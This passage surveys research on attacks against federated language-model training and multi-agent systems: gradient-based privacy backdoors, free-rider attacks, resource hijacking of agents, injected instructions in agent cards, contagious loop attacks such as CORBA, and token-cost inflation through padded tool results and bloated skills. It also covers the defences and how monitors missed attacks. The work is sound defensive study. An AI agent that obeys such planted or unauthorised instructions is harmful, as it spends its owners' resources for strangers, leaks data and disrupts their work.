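Recovering individual texts from gradients normally fails because many texts pass through the same unit and their gradients add up. The NeuroImprint attack, described in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), prevents this mixing. The aggregator sends out an adapter, a small trainable add-on to the model, whose units each respond only to a narrow range of inputs, so most texts activate a unit of their own. The attack works even with secure aggregation, which hides individual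 updates from the aggregator, because participants other than the target receive a version of the adapter that hardly reacts to their data.

Shi and colleagues report that NeuroImprint reconstructed 59% to 79% of a victim's 800 texts, although their detailed results include one case of 53%. The copies were nearly exact when training used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, many words were wrong, and average similarity to the original ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The adapter had little effect on the model's accuracy, so participants wouldn't notice it from the results. They might find it by inspecting the weights, since many rows of the adapter start out identical.

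*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) instead tampers with the pretrained model and its LoRA matrices. The attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from most of the models tested. When a participant trained on 64 texts at once, it recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens. The attack is not designed to keep the model useful, so a participant who checked the model's performance could notice it, but one round might already have been enough to take the data.

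Neither attack uses a prompt. An attacker who is only a participant can't carry them out, because they require control of the model that the federation distributes.

### Defences against extraction

Masking personal details before training is sound in principle, because a model can't memorise what isn't in its training data. The court experiment is a poor test of masking because so little of the measured leak came from fine-tuning. The main weakness of masking is that somebody has to label everything worth hiding. GPT-4o did most of the labelling for Hu and colleagues, and it agreed well but not perfectly with the students who checked a sample. A list of personal details also wouldn't cover other kinds of secrets, such as the position of a radar station.

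Furukawa and Oprea found a less demanding measure for their setting. A developer can have the model learn only from the answers in each example and use the questions as context. This cut the leak after poisoning from 6.48% to 1.70% for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and from 6.07% to 0.77% for Llama-3.1-8B on the mixed set. But the method protects only the questions. If the examples are court judgments paired with summaries, the model still learns from any names in the summaries.

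Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any single training example. In each step, the training program caps the influence of every example and adds random noise. Formally, if D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one example, then for every set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a very small allowance. When ε is 1, including an example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. Smaller budgets require more noise.

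Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, tested how well this works against extraction. They planted a sentence containing a secret code in a training set, in enough copies to make up 0.25% of it, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL. Then they had the model generate 1,000 candidate answers and ranked them by how closely they matched the true sentence. Their measure was

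exposure = log₂(1,000) − log₂(rank)

which is about 10 if the secret comes first and 1 if it comes 500th. Without differential privacy, models trained by LoRA or by full fine-tuning reached the maximum and could output the code directly. With a budget of 50, exposure fell sharply, and tighter budgets lowered it further but by less.

The formal guarantee can't explain this success. At a privacy budget of ε = 50, the factor e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, which rules out almost nothing. The guarantee also applies to one example at a time, and the secret appeared in about 92 examples. The noise seems to disrupt memorisation even when the budget is too large for the guarantee to offer meaningful protection. A cleverer attack might still succeed, and a name that appears in many of a court's records gets a much weaker guarantee than one that appears once.

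Du and colleagues found that the noise made every model worse at predicting text, though full fine-tuning and LoRA reduced performance the least. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the researchers trained them centrally. In a federation, each participant could add the noise before sending its update, which would also limit what a dishonest aggregator can reconstruct. Masking also limits reconstruction, since a detail that a participant removed before training can't be in its update.

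## Free-riding on shared models and on other people's agents

A participant in a federation can get the shared model without contributing to it, because the aggregator cannot see what each participant did between rounds. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the free-rider attack, in which a participant with no data makes up an update to collect the reward for training.

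Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, explain why members are tempted to free-ride. Training uses computing power and bandwidth and carries some risk to privacy, while the benefits come late, are uncertain and go to every member, including those who contributed nothing.

### Three ways to fake an update

The simplest free-rider sends back the model it has just received, which Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, call plain free-riding. Its update is zero. In a federation of five equal participants, the averaging step becomes

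w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/5) × [Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ + 0]

The model therefore moves 80% as far per round as it would without the free-rider. If the honest participants would raise a weight by 0.10 on average, that weight rises by 0.08.

This slows training but does not change the final model. Suppose an honest round closes half the remaining gap between a weight and its best value. With the free-rider, a round closes 80% of that half, or 40% of the gap, so closing 99% of the gap takes about nine rounds instead of seven. Fraboni and colleagues prove more generally that, on average, training with free-riders converges to the model that the honest participants would have reached alone. The proof assumes that each participant's error follows a simple bowl-shaped curve around its best value, which only approximates real networks.

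If the aggregator weights participants by the amount of data they report, a free-rider slows training more when it claims more data. A free-rider that claims half of all the data halves the size of every training step. Larger claims also make the final model less predictable, so a free-rider that wants a good model has a reason to claim little data.

The proof compares the outcome with the honest participants' model, not with the model that everyone's data would have produced. The difference matters in the military scenario because the free-rider that Lee and colleagues describe has data but withholds it. If one ally withholds the only recordings of a certain radar, the others' model can't learn from those recordings, however many rounds they run.

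A plain free-rider returns the shared model unchanged, so an aggregator can catch it by looking for updates of exactly zero. A disguised free-rider avoids this by adding a little random noise to the model before returning it. The noise is as likely to raise a weight as to lower it, and averaging with four honest updates shrinks it to a fifth of its size. Fraboni and colleagues show that training still converges on average.

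A free-rider can also replay the last change. It subtracts the previous shared model from the current one and sends the difference as its own update, which takes no data and almost no computation. With one replaying participant among five,

new step = 0.8 × honest average + 0.2 × previous step

If the honest average is 0.10 and the previous step was also 0.10, the new step is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. Training is no longer delayed, so slow progress doesn't reveal the free-rider. The replayed step is wrong only when the pace of training changes. If the honest average falls to 0.05, the model still moves by 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

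### Catching a participant that has stopped training

Lin and colleagues also proposed a detector that learns what honest updates look like and flags unusual ones. It needs honest updates to learn from, which a new federation may not have. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) avoids this requirement and focuses on participants that start out honest and later begin free-riding. In cross-silo learning, the participants are a few organisations rather than many personal devices. An organisation may stop training during a long collaboration if its budget shrinks or a partner becomes a competitor. A contract can oblige it to continue, but the other participants still need a way to check that it does.

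Nakamura's method, S2-WEF, uses a by-product of real training. A participant trains in many small steps, and each step changes some weights more than others. In each round:

1. Every participant counts how many of its steps changed each weight in the model's second-to-last layer by more than the average amount. It sends this table of counts with its update.
2. The aggregator uses the last two shared models to calculate the table that a replaying free-rider would send.
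3. It gives each participant one score for resemblance to the simulated table and another for deviation from the other participants' tables.
4. It looks for two clearly separate groups of participants. If at least half of the more unusual group also exceed a threshold on either score, it leaves that group's updates out of the average.

The resemblance score is

resemblance = cosine similarity ÷ distance

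where cosine similarity measures whether the high and low counts fall in the same places, and distance measures how much the counts differ. An exact replay has a distance of almost zero and so a very high score. The deviation score is for free-riders that send noise. In tests on the Adult dataset, which contains personal records for predicting income, the resemblance score alone missed every noisy free-rider. The deviation score alone missed every free-rider that used Nakamura's own improved replay, which splits the old change into small fake steps so that the counts look natural.

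The main experiments used ten participants, one of which began free-riding in the third round. Nakamura tried five attacks on four datasets, with the data spread evenly or unevenly among participants, for a total of 40 settings. S2-WEF's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.861 in the other. The table compares S2-WEF with an older method that only checks participants against one another. The table's results are all for a simple replay with unevenly spread data.

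| Data | Model | F1, older method | F1, S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet, a small image network | 0.184 | 0.992 |
| Adult (income records) | Small general-purpose network | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet, a larger image network | 0.000 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | ResNet | 0.989 | 0.989 |

All these scores come from runs that contained a free-rider. When every participant was honest, S2-WEF wrongly flagged 8.8% of updates on Adult and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. With a free-rider present, the published precision figures imply false alarm rates of about 1.0% and 0.4%. A likely reason is that a real free-rider forms the unusual group by itself, while in an honest federation the method sometimes finds one by chance.

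Excluding a few honest updates did little harm, changing the model's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Falsely accusing an ally is more serious. If false alarms fall evenly on all members, a rule that expelled anyone flagged once would expel almost every honest member within 50 rounds. Nakamura's system does not expel anyone. It protects the shared model from fake updates, but the free-riders it catches still receive the model, which is what they wanted.

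S2-WEF also checks only whether a participant trained, not what it trained on. An ally could complete every training step using old public documents and withhold its intelligence reports. Its counts would come from real training, so they might look no stranger than those of an honest member with unusual data. This is probably the easiest way to free-ride in the military scenario, and Nakamura's five attacks do not include it.

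Nakamura did not test the method on a language model and leaves that to future work. With LoRA, the method would have to count changes in the small matrices that participants send. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) screens LoRA updates from language models with a classifier trained on labelled examples of benign and malicious updates, but the classifier is designed to detect participants that try to corrupt the model. It would probably pass a replayed update, because that is an average of recent, mostly honest work. All of these checks require the aggregator to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

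### Measuring and rewarding contributions

A federation could instead measure what each update adds and reward members accordingly. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, score the final layer of each update by how evenly its strength is spread over the classes that the model has to tell apart:

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_C log p_C)

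Here p₁ is the share of the update's strength that goes to the first class, and C is the number of classes. With four classes, an update that affects all four equally scores log 4, or about 1.39, while one that affects a single class scores 0. In tests on image data, the scores mostly tracked how accurate each participant's model was when trained alone.

A high score does not prove that a participant trained, because random noise spreads across all classes and a disguised free-rider could therefore do well on this measure. Ukaye and colleagues also offer a version that considers how well an update agrees with the average, which random noise would not. However, a replayed change would probably do well on both measures. Ukaye and colleagues also point out that considering agreement with the average can penalise a useful update for being different. For example, the ally with the only recordings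 of a radar might look like a poor contributor.

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe ways to turn such scores into rewards. In a reverse auction, for example, participants state a price for their updates and the aggregator buys the cheapest. A contract can offer larger rewards for more or better data. Some federations could give weak contributors a weaker model, which would reduce the benefit of free-riding. An alliance may not want to do this if its members must fight together using the same model. Lee and colleagues call for "clear detection methods and fair contribution policies" but do not specify either.

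### Getting work out of someone else's agent

Outsiders receive no shared model, but they may be able to use an organisation's agents. In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied resource hijacking with the benchmark ResourceHijackBench, which has 300 scenarios with three prompts each. A language model generated them, and the researchers used fixed rules to remove invalid and duplicate ones. The scenarios cover six types of resource: computing hardware, credentials and permissions, budgets and quotas, identity and reputation, private knowledge, and communication channels.

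Each agent ran in OpenClaw, the personal-agent program that Zhang and colleagues attacked with their worm, and had access to simulated resources. The environment recorded what each agent did, so an agent that only claimed to have run a job did not automatically count as hijacked. For comparison, the researchers also had the attacker ask for the resource itself, such as the key to a paid online service, instead of asking the agent to use the service for him.

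| Model | Success when asking for the resource | Success when asking the agent to use it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% | 79.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% | 62.4 |

The models usually protected keys and passwords but often failed to check who their work was for. A request for a password is suspicious in almost any context, but training a model on a company's graphics processors is the same operation whether the company or a stranger benefits.

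Only 4.8% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's failed cases were refusals or other safety responses. In most of the rest, it never used the resource, so its lower rate does not mean that it was more careful. Safety responses stopped about 1.4% of all attempts with Gemini-3.5-Flash, compared with 5.3% with GPT-5.5, the model with the highest success rate. A more capable successor to Gemini-3.5-Flash could therefore be easier to exploit.

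The scoring may have raised all these figures. Automatic rules settled the clear cases, and GPT-5.5 judged the others. The system rechecked runs that GPT-5.5 judged safe, but the researchers describe no such check for runs it judged unsafe, so corrections could only increase the number of successful attacks. GPT-5.5 also scored the requests for the resource itself, so the one-sided check can't explain gaps of 62 points or more unless GPT-5.5 made a great many mistakes.

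Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack outside the benchmark. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an attacker asked an agent to evaluate a model. The agent did so through its owner's paid account and returned the results without revealing the key. In a group chat on Lark, a workplace messaging app, an agent used its owner's GPUs to fine-tune a model for an attacker. Both agents belonged to the researchers, so these cases show that the attack works on real platforms but don't show how many other people's agents would comply.

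Free-riding on someone else's agent harms the victim more directly than free-riding in federated training. A free-rider in a federation can copy the shared model without leaving less of it for the others, but an attacker who uses someone else's graphics processor takes computing time that the owner has paid for and can't use. Attacks that only make an agent waste tokens belong under disruption, because they harm the owner without getting any work done for the attacker.

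### Injection or a plain request

The Moltbook and Lark attackers asked for what they wanted. This counts as direct injection under the broad definition of prompt injection, because someone without authority typed an instruction and the agent followed it. The same applies to all 900 benchmark prompts if the person asking has no right to the resource. The narrower definition that Vassilev and colleagues use for NIST requires the attacker's text to compete with instructions from a more trusted source. An agent with no rule about who may use the graphics processors has no such instructions, so asking it for access would not count as injection under this definition.

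The unprotected agents in the benchmark received no verified information about who was asking. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they completed 90.4% of ordinary tasks for the resource's owner and 84.1% of the attacker's tasks. The small difference suggests that they mostly followed instructions from whoever gave them, as a personal assistant with one user normally should.

Zeng and colleagues divide the prompts equally into direct, implicit and persistent-context attacks, but each test consists of one user message, and they don't publish separate success rates for the three types. The high success rates therefore don't show how often a planted document would hijack an agent working for its real owner, which would be indirect injection in every sense.

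The attacker's request may contain nothing that looks wrong, so a defence that does not check who sent it must either allow the job for everyone or refuse it to everyone. Two of the existing defences that Zeng and colleagues tested look for unsafe or misdirected behaviour. AgentDoG barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 84.1% to 83.0%. LlamaFirewall reduced it to 55.1%, but the agent then completed only 65.4% of ordinary tasks. A written safety policy in the agent's instructions gave similar results, with an attack success rate of 57.1% and 64.6% of ordinary tasks completed.

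### ResGate

Zeng and colleagues propose a defence called ResGate, which checks each request before the agent starts work. A small language model reads the request and fills in a form with the type of resource, the purpose and the action, such as checking a balance or spending money. An ordinary program then looks up whether the logged-in user is allowed to do that. It ignores any claim of permission in the request, and it refuses the request if the form is incomplete or the type of resource is unknown.

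| Resource | Success without defence | Success with ResGate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and reputation | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| Communication channels | 68.9% | 12.0% |
| Computing hardware | 76.9% | 12.7% |
| Budgets and quotas | 93.9% | 19.3% |
| Credentials and permissions | 92.0% | 32.7% |
| Private knowledge | 87.3% | 58.7% |
| Average | 84.1% | 23.6% |

The researchers ran ResGate on the 750 attacks that had worked without it and counted every attack it let through as successful. The program's rules allowed strangers only to check the status of a resource, so any attack that got through must have done so because the small model failed to notice the resource or mistook the request for a status check. ResGate may have protected private knowledge so badly because a request to summarise internal notes can look much like a request to summarise text that the user has supplied, which needs no permission.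 An attacker who knew about ResGate could also try to word requests so that the small model misreads them.

Agents completed 89.3% of ordinary tasks with the gate and 90.4% without it, but the changes were larger for some types of task. Success on communication tasks fell from 95.3% to 78.0%, while success on hardware tasks rose from 85.3% to 97.3%. A gate that can only block requests should not improve an agent's performance, so something else probably differed between the runs, and the gate could reduce overall completion by more than 1.1 points.

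The test also used simpler permissions than most offices have. The attacker could only check status, and the legitimate user had full rights to every resource. A real company has many people in between, such as an employee who may use the graphics processors for one project but not for another. The small model records the purpose of a request, but the program checks only the type of resource, the action and the person, so it would let that employee use the processors for anything.

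ResGate also would not stop most indirect injection, because it checks only the user's request. In OMNI-LEAK, it would have approved the manager's harmless question before the planted text arrived. To stop that attack, a gate would need to check each action as the agent takes it, including what led to the action.

### Winning work by description

An attacker can also profit from a multi-agent system by getting their own agent selected for tasks. When agents belong to different organisations, an orchestrator may look for outside agents by reading their agent cards. Under Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google released in April 2025, each card is at a standard web address and lists the agent's name, skills and other details, partly in free text. An orchestrator puts that text into its model's input before choosing an agent, so the card's author can influence the choice before the agent has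 done anything.

This can take very little, as Qiao and colleagues' flight-booking test showed. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists ten ways to manipulate a card, only some of which involve injected instructions. A card can contain instructions for the orchestrator to choose its agent, or for a security checker to approve it. It can also exaggerate the agent's accuracy, advertise skills the agent lacks, or use look-alike characters to get past a filter. The protocol lets publishers sign their cards, but a signature proves who published a claim, not that the claim is true.

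To find out how common such cards are, the researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid public cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people independently judged the text of each card, discussed their disagreements, and rated 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent and contained an instruction to recommend that agent above all others. The researchers could not survey cards in private directories, and the judges did not test whether the agents worked as described.

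The researchers also built a checker, SECCARD, which combines fixed rules with a language-model judge. They tested nine models as the judge on the real cards and on 260 synthetic cards, all of which contained attacks. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Judge | Share of the 28 suspicious or malicious real cards flagged | Share of the 282 benign real cards flagged | Share of synthetic attacks detected |
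|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 25.8% |

Detection of synthetic attacks ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, and false alarms on real cards from 0.7% to 46.5%. Mistral Nemo scored low on synthetic cards partly because a malicious one counted as detected only if the judge called it malicious, while for real cards "suspicious" was enough. Even GPT-5.5 flagged 14 benign real cards along with 25 bad ones, so more than a third of the businesses it would have turned away had done nothing wrong.

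Claude Opus 4.8 caught 97% of synthetic cards with explicit instructions but only 57% of those with exaggerated claims. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 97% and 31%. Exaggerated claims are hard for any judge to tell apart from ordinary marketing, because honest companies also call their products the best. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured only detection, not how often the cards would have fooled an actual orchestrator.

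### Choosing agents without reading their claims

Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, take descriptions out of the decision altogether. They did test a working router, the component that assigns requests to agents. When the router read agents' descriptions, instructions planted in a description succeeded in at least 67.3% of cases. Their alternative, ANTAP, first gives every agent the same set of trusted test questions. An agent gets +1 for a correct answer without unauthorised tool use and −1 otherwise. From these results, ANTAP calculates a list of numbers W for each agent. When a new request arrives, it turns the request into an embedding z and computes

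score = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W_d z_d

where d is the length of the embedding. The agent with the highest score gets the job. An agent that did well on questions about contracts will score highly on similar requests, whatever its description claims.

Attacks through descriptions then had a success rate near zero because the router never reads the text. But an agent's past results may not predict its future behaviour. An outside provider could pass the test with a good model and then switch to a cheaper one. Alsheich and colleagues also assume that the test questions are secret, or at least untampered with, and that they include whatever would trigger an agent's hidden bad behaviour. Testing each new agent takes time and money, which makes finding agents on the open web less convenient.

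An agent's apparent identity also influences orchestrators. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four helpers, one of which had a risky goal, and varied the labels showing which developer's model each helper used. Swapping the labels for "same family as the orchestrator" and "different family" made orchestrators nearly three times as likely to obtain the risky helper's response. In the published examples, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole effect.

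When another helper contradicted the risky one, orchestrators still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average, though this failure occurred in only 760 of the 27,826 valid runs. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of Mao and colleagues' three defences. Like ANTAP, it reduces the information that could mislead the orchestrator.

### Free-riding or fraud

Suppose the recruiter's orchestrator needs an outside agent to check applicants' references and chooses one because of a false claim on its card. If the agent takes the fee and invents the references, its owner has committed fraud. If it copies the applicants' records, the attack is data leakage. If it does an adequate job, the recruiter may lose little, and the main victims are competitors with better agents and more accurate cards.

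Fraud describes most of these cases better than free-riding does. A free-rider in a federation may also lie by pretending to have trained, but it does so to hide that it did not contribute to a model the members own together. The recruiter and the reference checker own nothing together, and the recruiter hands over money and data because of a false statement, as in ordinary fraud. Free-riding fits better when an agent displays a trusted company's name, because the agent benefits from a reputation that the company built, although it also deceives the customer.

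Of the four military classes, false information is the closest to fraud, but it describes the attacker's method, not the attacker's gain. The cryptocurrency card is even harder to classify. If its agent works well, the owner has neither cheated his customers nor used anything without paying. He has still planted an instruction for other people's orchestrators to follow, so the card is an attempt at prompt injection, though its only aim may be advertising.

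## System disruption

Disruption can stop agents, make them ruinously expensive to run, or make a shared model worse or unsafe. Planted text can cause the first two, but lasting damage to a shared model requires tampering with its training.

### Agents stuck in loops

An agent chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action until it judges the task finished or reaches its step limit. An attacker can stop the agent from finishing the task by making it take pointless actions until it reaches the limit.

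In an early test of this idea, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, added to users' requests a sentence telling the agent to repeat its last action many times. Across 144 simulated tasks, agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of the time without the sentence and 59.4% with it. The failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2.

Few users would sabotage their own requests, so the results for text from other sources matter more. The researchers built working email and spreadsheet agents. The loop instruction stopped the email agent in 90% of cases when it was part of the request, but in only 20% when it came in an email. In a data file, it never stopped the spreadsheet agent. But when the attacker controlled the spreadsheet agent and used it to send results to the email agent, the email agent got stuck in 80% of cases. An attacker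 can therefore still use an agent that resists planted text in its own files to disrupt a weaker one.

The researchers also asked the model whether each injected instruction was harmful or against policy. It flagged all the instructions to steal data and none of the instructions to loop. Repeating an action is not harmful in itself, so a check for harmful content is likely to miss instructions to loop.

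### CORBA

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, combined such a loop with self-replication. The name is short for "contagious recursive blocking attack", and the attack works like this:

1. An agent reads the planted instruction and answers with a message that amounts to the same instruction.
2. That message returns to the agent's own input, so the agent gives the same answer on its next turn and never gets back to its task.
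3. The message also goes to the agent's neighbours, meaning the agents it can write to, and they start doing the same.

An agent is reachable if a message can get to it from the first victim, either directly or through other agents. In the formal version of the attack, every reachable agent stops doing useful work after a finite number of steps. If b is the first victim, R(b) is the set of agents reachable from it and the attack begins at time t, then

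for every agent r in R(b), there is a delay d ≥ 0 such that r is blocked at time t + d

Suppose the recruiter's office has grown to five agents. The orchestrator exchanges messages with the database agent and the email agent, and the email agent also exchanges messages with a calendar agent. A reporting agent sends the orchestrator a summary every morning but receives nothing. If a planted CV blocks the database agent, the orchestrator stops one step later, the email agent after two steps and the calendar agent after three. The attack cannot reach the reporting agent, which keeps working, although no other agent acts on its summaries. If the attack starts with the reporting agent instead, it can reach all five agents, and the calendar agent is again the last to stop, after three steps.

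This assumes that every agent obeys the instruction and passes it on intact, which real agents sometimes fail to do. Zhou and colleagues tested the attack in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with ten trials per setting and a random first victim. For comparison, they took the loop instruction from *Breaking Agents* and added a request that each agent tell the others to loop. The table shows the average share of agents blocked in groups of five that shared one chat history.

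| Model | AutoGen: CORBA | AutoGen: older attack | Camel: CORBA | Camel: older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 62% | 76% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 74% | 60% | 68% |

The researchers conclude that CORBA outperforms the older attack, but the results depend on the model. They tested 24 combinations of model, framework and group size (three, five or ten agents). CORBA blocked more agents than the older attack in 14 combinations, the same number in two and fewer in eight, including all six with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its advantage was clearest in groups of ten with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

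The attack peaked after an average of 1.6 turns with three agents, 1.8 with five and 1.9 with ten. These times were the same for every model and both frameworks, even where few agents were blocked. They are close to 2 − 1/n, where n is the number of agents. This is the expected average if the agents speak in a fixed order and all see the message at once, because one turn is then enough only when the first victim speaks first. The times therefore probably reflect the speaking order rather than how well each model resisted.

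The network's layout mattered more when agents could write only to their neighbours. The next table averages the results for the same four models.

| Layout | Agents blocked by CORBA | Turns to reach the peak | Agents blocked by the older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one agent in the centre) | 95% | 4.0 | 75% |
| Ring | 91% | 4.9 | 52% |
| Chain | 83% | 6.0 | 44% |
| Tree | 80% | 5.8 | 45% |
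| Random | 72% | 6.1 | 42% |

In a star, chain, ring or tree with messages going both ways, every agent can reach every other, so the formal condition would predict 100%. The star came closest to that figure. Any two of its outer agents are only two steps apart, which also makes it the fastest layout for an attack. Systems with an orchestrator and helpers usually use this layout.

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o monitor the agents' messages, and it stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks. Its instructions listed violence, pornography and other safety hazards, none of which appear in an instruction to repeat a message. A simple program that counts near-identical messages might do better, but they did not try one. They tested no model newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the shares in the tables may not apply to current systems. Self-copying text in general still spread among several newer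 models in the *AgentWorm* tests.

CORBA fits NIST's definition of an availability attack, but none of the four military scenarios clearly does. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, also lists CORBA as one. Some systems add a guardrail, a separate service that checks every message between agents, but attackers can target the guardrail too. According to *From Shield to Target* (2026), text that makes a shared guardrail reason for too long can cause delays throughout the agents' workflow.

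### Tasks that succeed at many times the cost

A blocked agent is easy to notice because its work doesn't get done. An attacker who wants to waste the owner's money may prefer the task to succeed, because the owner then has less reason to look at the log.

Costs can grow quickly because most agents send the model the whole history of a task at every step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, describe how an attacker who controls the results of one tool can exploit this. If the first request contains P tokens, every tool result adds T tokens and the agent calls the model N times, then

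total input = N × P + [N × (N − 1) ÷ 2] × T

With P at 2,000, T at 1,000 and ten calls, the total is 65,000 tokens. If the attacker pads each result to 10,000 tokens, the total rises to 470,000. If the padded results also lead the agent to request more pages, for 20 calls in all, it reaches 1.94 million. Padding needs no instruction, so only the text that leads the agent to request more pages could be prompt injection.

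In 243 test runs on six model families, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal session. Deleting old tool results would limit the damage, but agents then succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases where the task depended on earlier results. When a program compressed the results instead, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider's model and 11 of 12 with another's.

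In *SKILLBLOAT*, Zheng and Chen (2026) inflated costs through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to help a coding agent with a certain kind of task. The attacker publishes a skill that still does its job but adds needless work, such as repeated quality checks, retries after invented errors or long reports. This is indirect prompt injection because the user installed the skill for its stated purpose and did not authorise the extra work.

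Zheng and Chen paired each of 50 real skills with one task. For each pair, a language model wrote 15 versions of the skill that added different kinds of extra work. It then revised the most expensive version five times, using records of the target agent's actions. The table compares the most expensive version for each task with the original skill, and shows the effect of limiting the agent's output to twice the normal amount.

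| Agent and model | Average increase in tokens | Median increase | Completed with original skill | Completed with attack | Completed with attack and output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.3 times | 4.9 times | 76% | 80% | 62% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.4 times | 4.0 times | 90% | 92% | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.1 times | 6.1 times | 86% | 92% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.0 times | 4.4 times | 94% | 88% | 64% |

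A language model judged whether each task was complete. The attack had no clear effect on these judgments, because with 50 tasks per row, the small differences between the original and attacked skills could easily be due to chance.

The largest increase with GPT-5.5 came on a simple job, sorting the entries of a meditation diary into four categories. The normal run used three commands and cost $0.21. The attacked run used 28 commands, edited files ten times and cost $5.41. Such cases raise the average increase. The total cost of all 50 tasks with GPT-5.5 rose by a smaller factor, about 3.5, from $133.34 to $464.31.

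These figures are for an attacker who can try 20 versions of a skill on the victim's exact task and keep the best. Real attackers would have to guess what people will use the skill for. That may not hinder them much, because when the researchers gave ten of the finished skills new inputs of the same kind, the increase was still 92% as large on average.

### Why a spending limit is not enough

The limit on output cut the average increase to between 1.24 and 1.39 times the normal number of tokens, but it also left many tasks unfinished. A limit on the total applies equally to useful work and padding, so an agent that uses up its allowance on needless checks may run out before it has done what the user asked. The attacker then stops the work without running up a large bill. Zheng and Chen applied the limit only to attacked runs, but a legitimate task that needed more than twice the usual output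 would presumably fail as well.

Operating systems have long used quotas to stop one program from taking all of a computer's resources. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with a list of 116 standard operating-system mechanisms and found 65 missing, including resource quotas. *Persistent Billable State* audited 95 public code repositories for connecting agents to tools and found that only 17 had any safeguard against runaway use, and only one had a limit on cost.

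Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose a more selective kind of budget:

1. A trusted program called the host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks. The agent can plan its work within a subtask but can't add new ones.
2. Each subtask gets a single budget of tokens, based on what tasks of the same kind used in normal runs. Starting again does not bring a new budget.
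3. Before every call to the model, a gateway reserves the most that the call could use. If 20,000 tokens remain and a call has 15,000 tokens of input and up to 8,000 of output, the gateway refuses it. After a call, it returns whatever the model didn't use.
4. The host accepts a subtask as complete only after checking the actual records, for example whether a customer's order has changed. It then gives the next subtask a short list of facts in place of the full history, which leaves most padding behind.
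5. If a subtask runs out of budget or stops making progress, the host can resume it from the last verified state with tokens from a recovery pool. All subtasks share this pool, and nothing refills it.

Without an attack, the system did almost no harm to performance. On a benchmark of customer-service and similar tasks, agents running on Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks with or without the system, and used 0.2% more tokens with it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate rose from 83% to 86% when the system was added. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack.

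| Attack | Average tokens without the defence | Average tokens with it | Change in tokens | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −76.9% | −3 points |
| Padding added to up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | −14 points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | +5 points |

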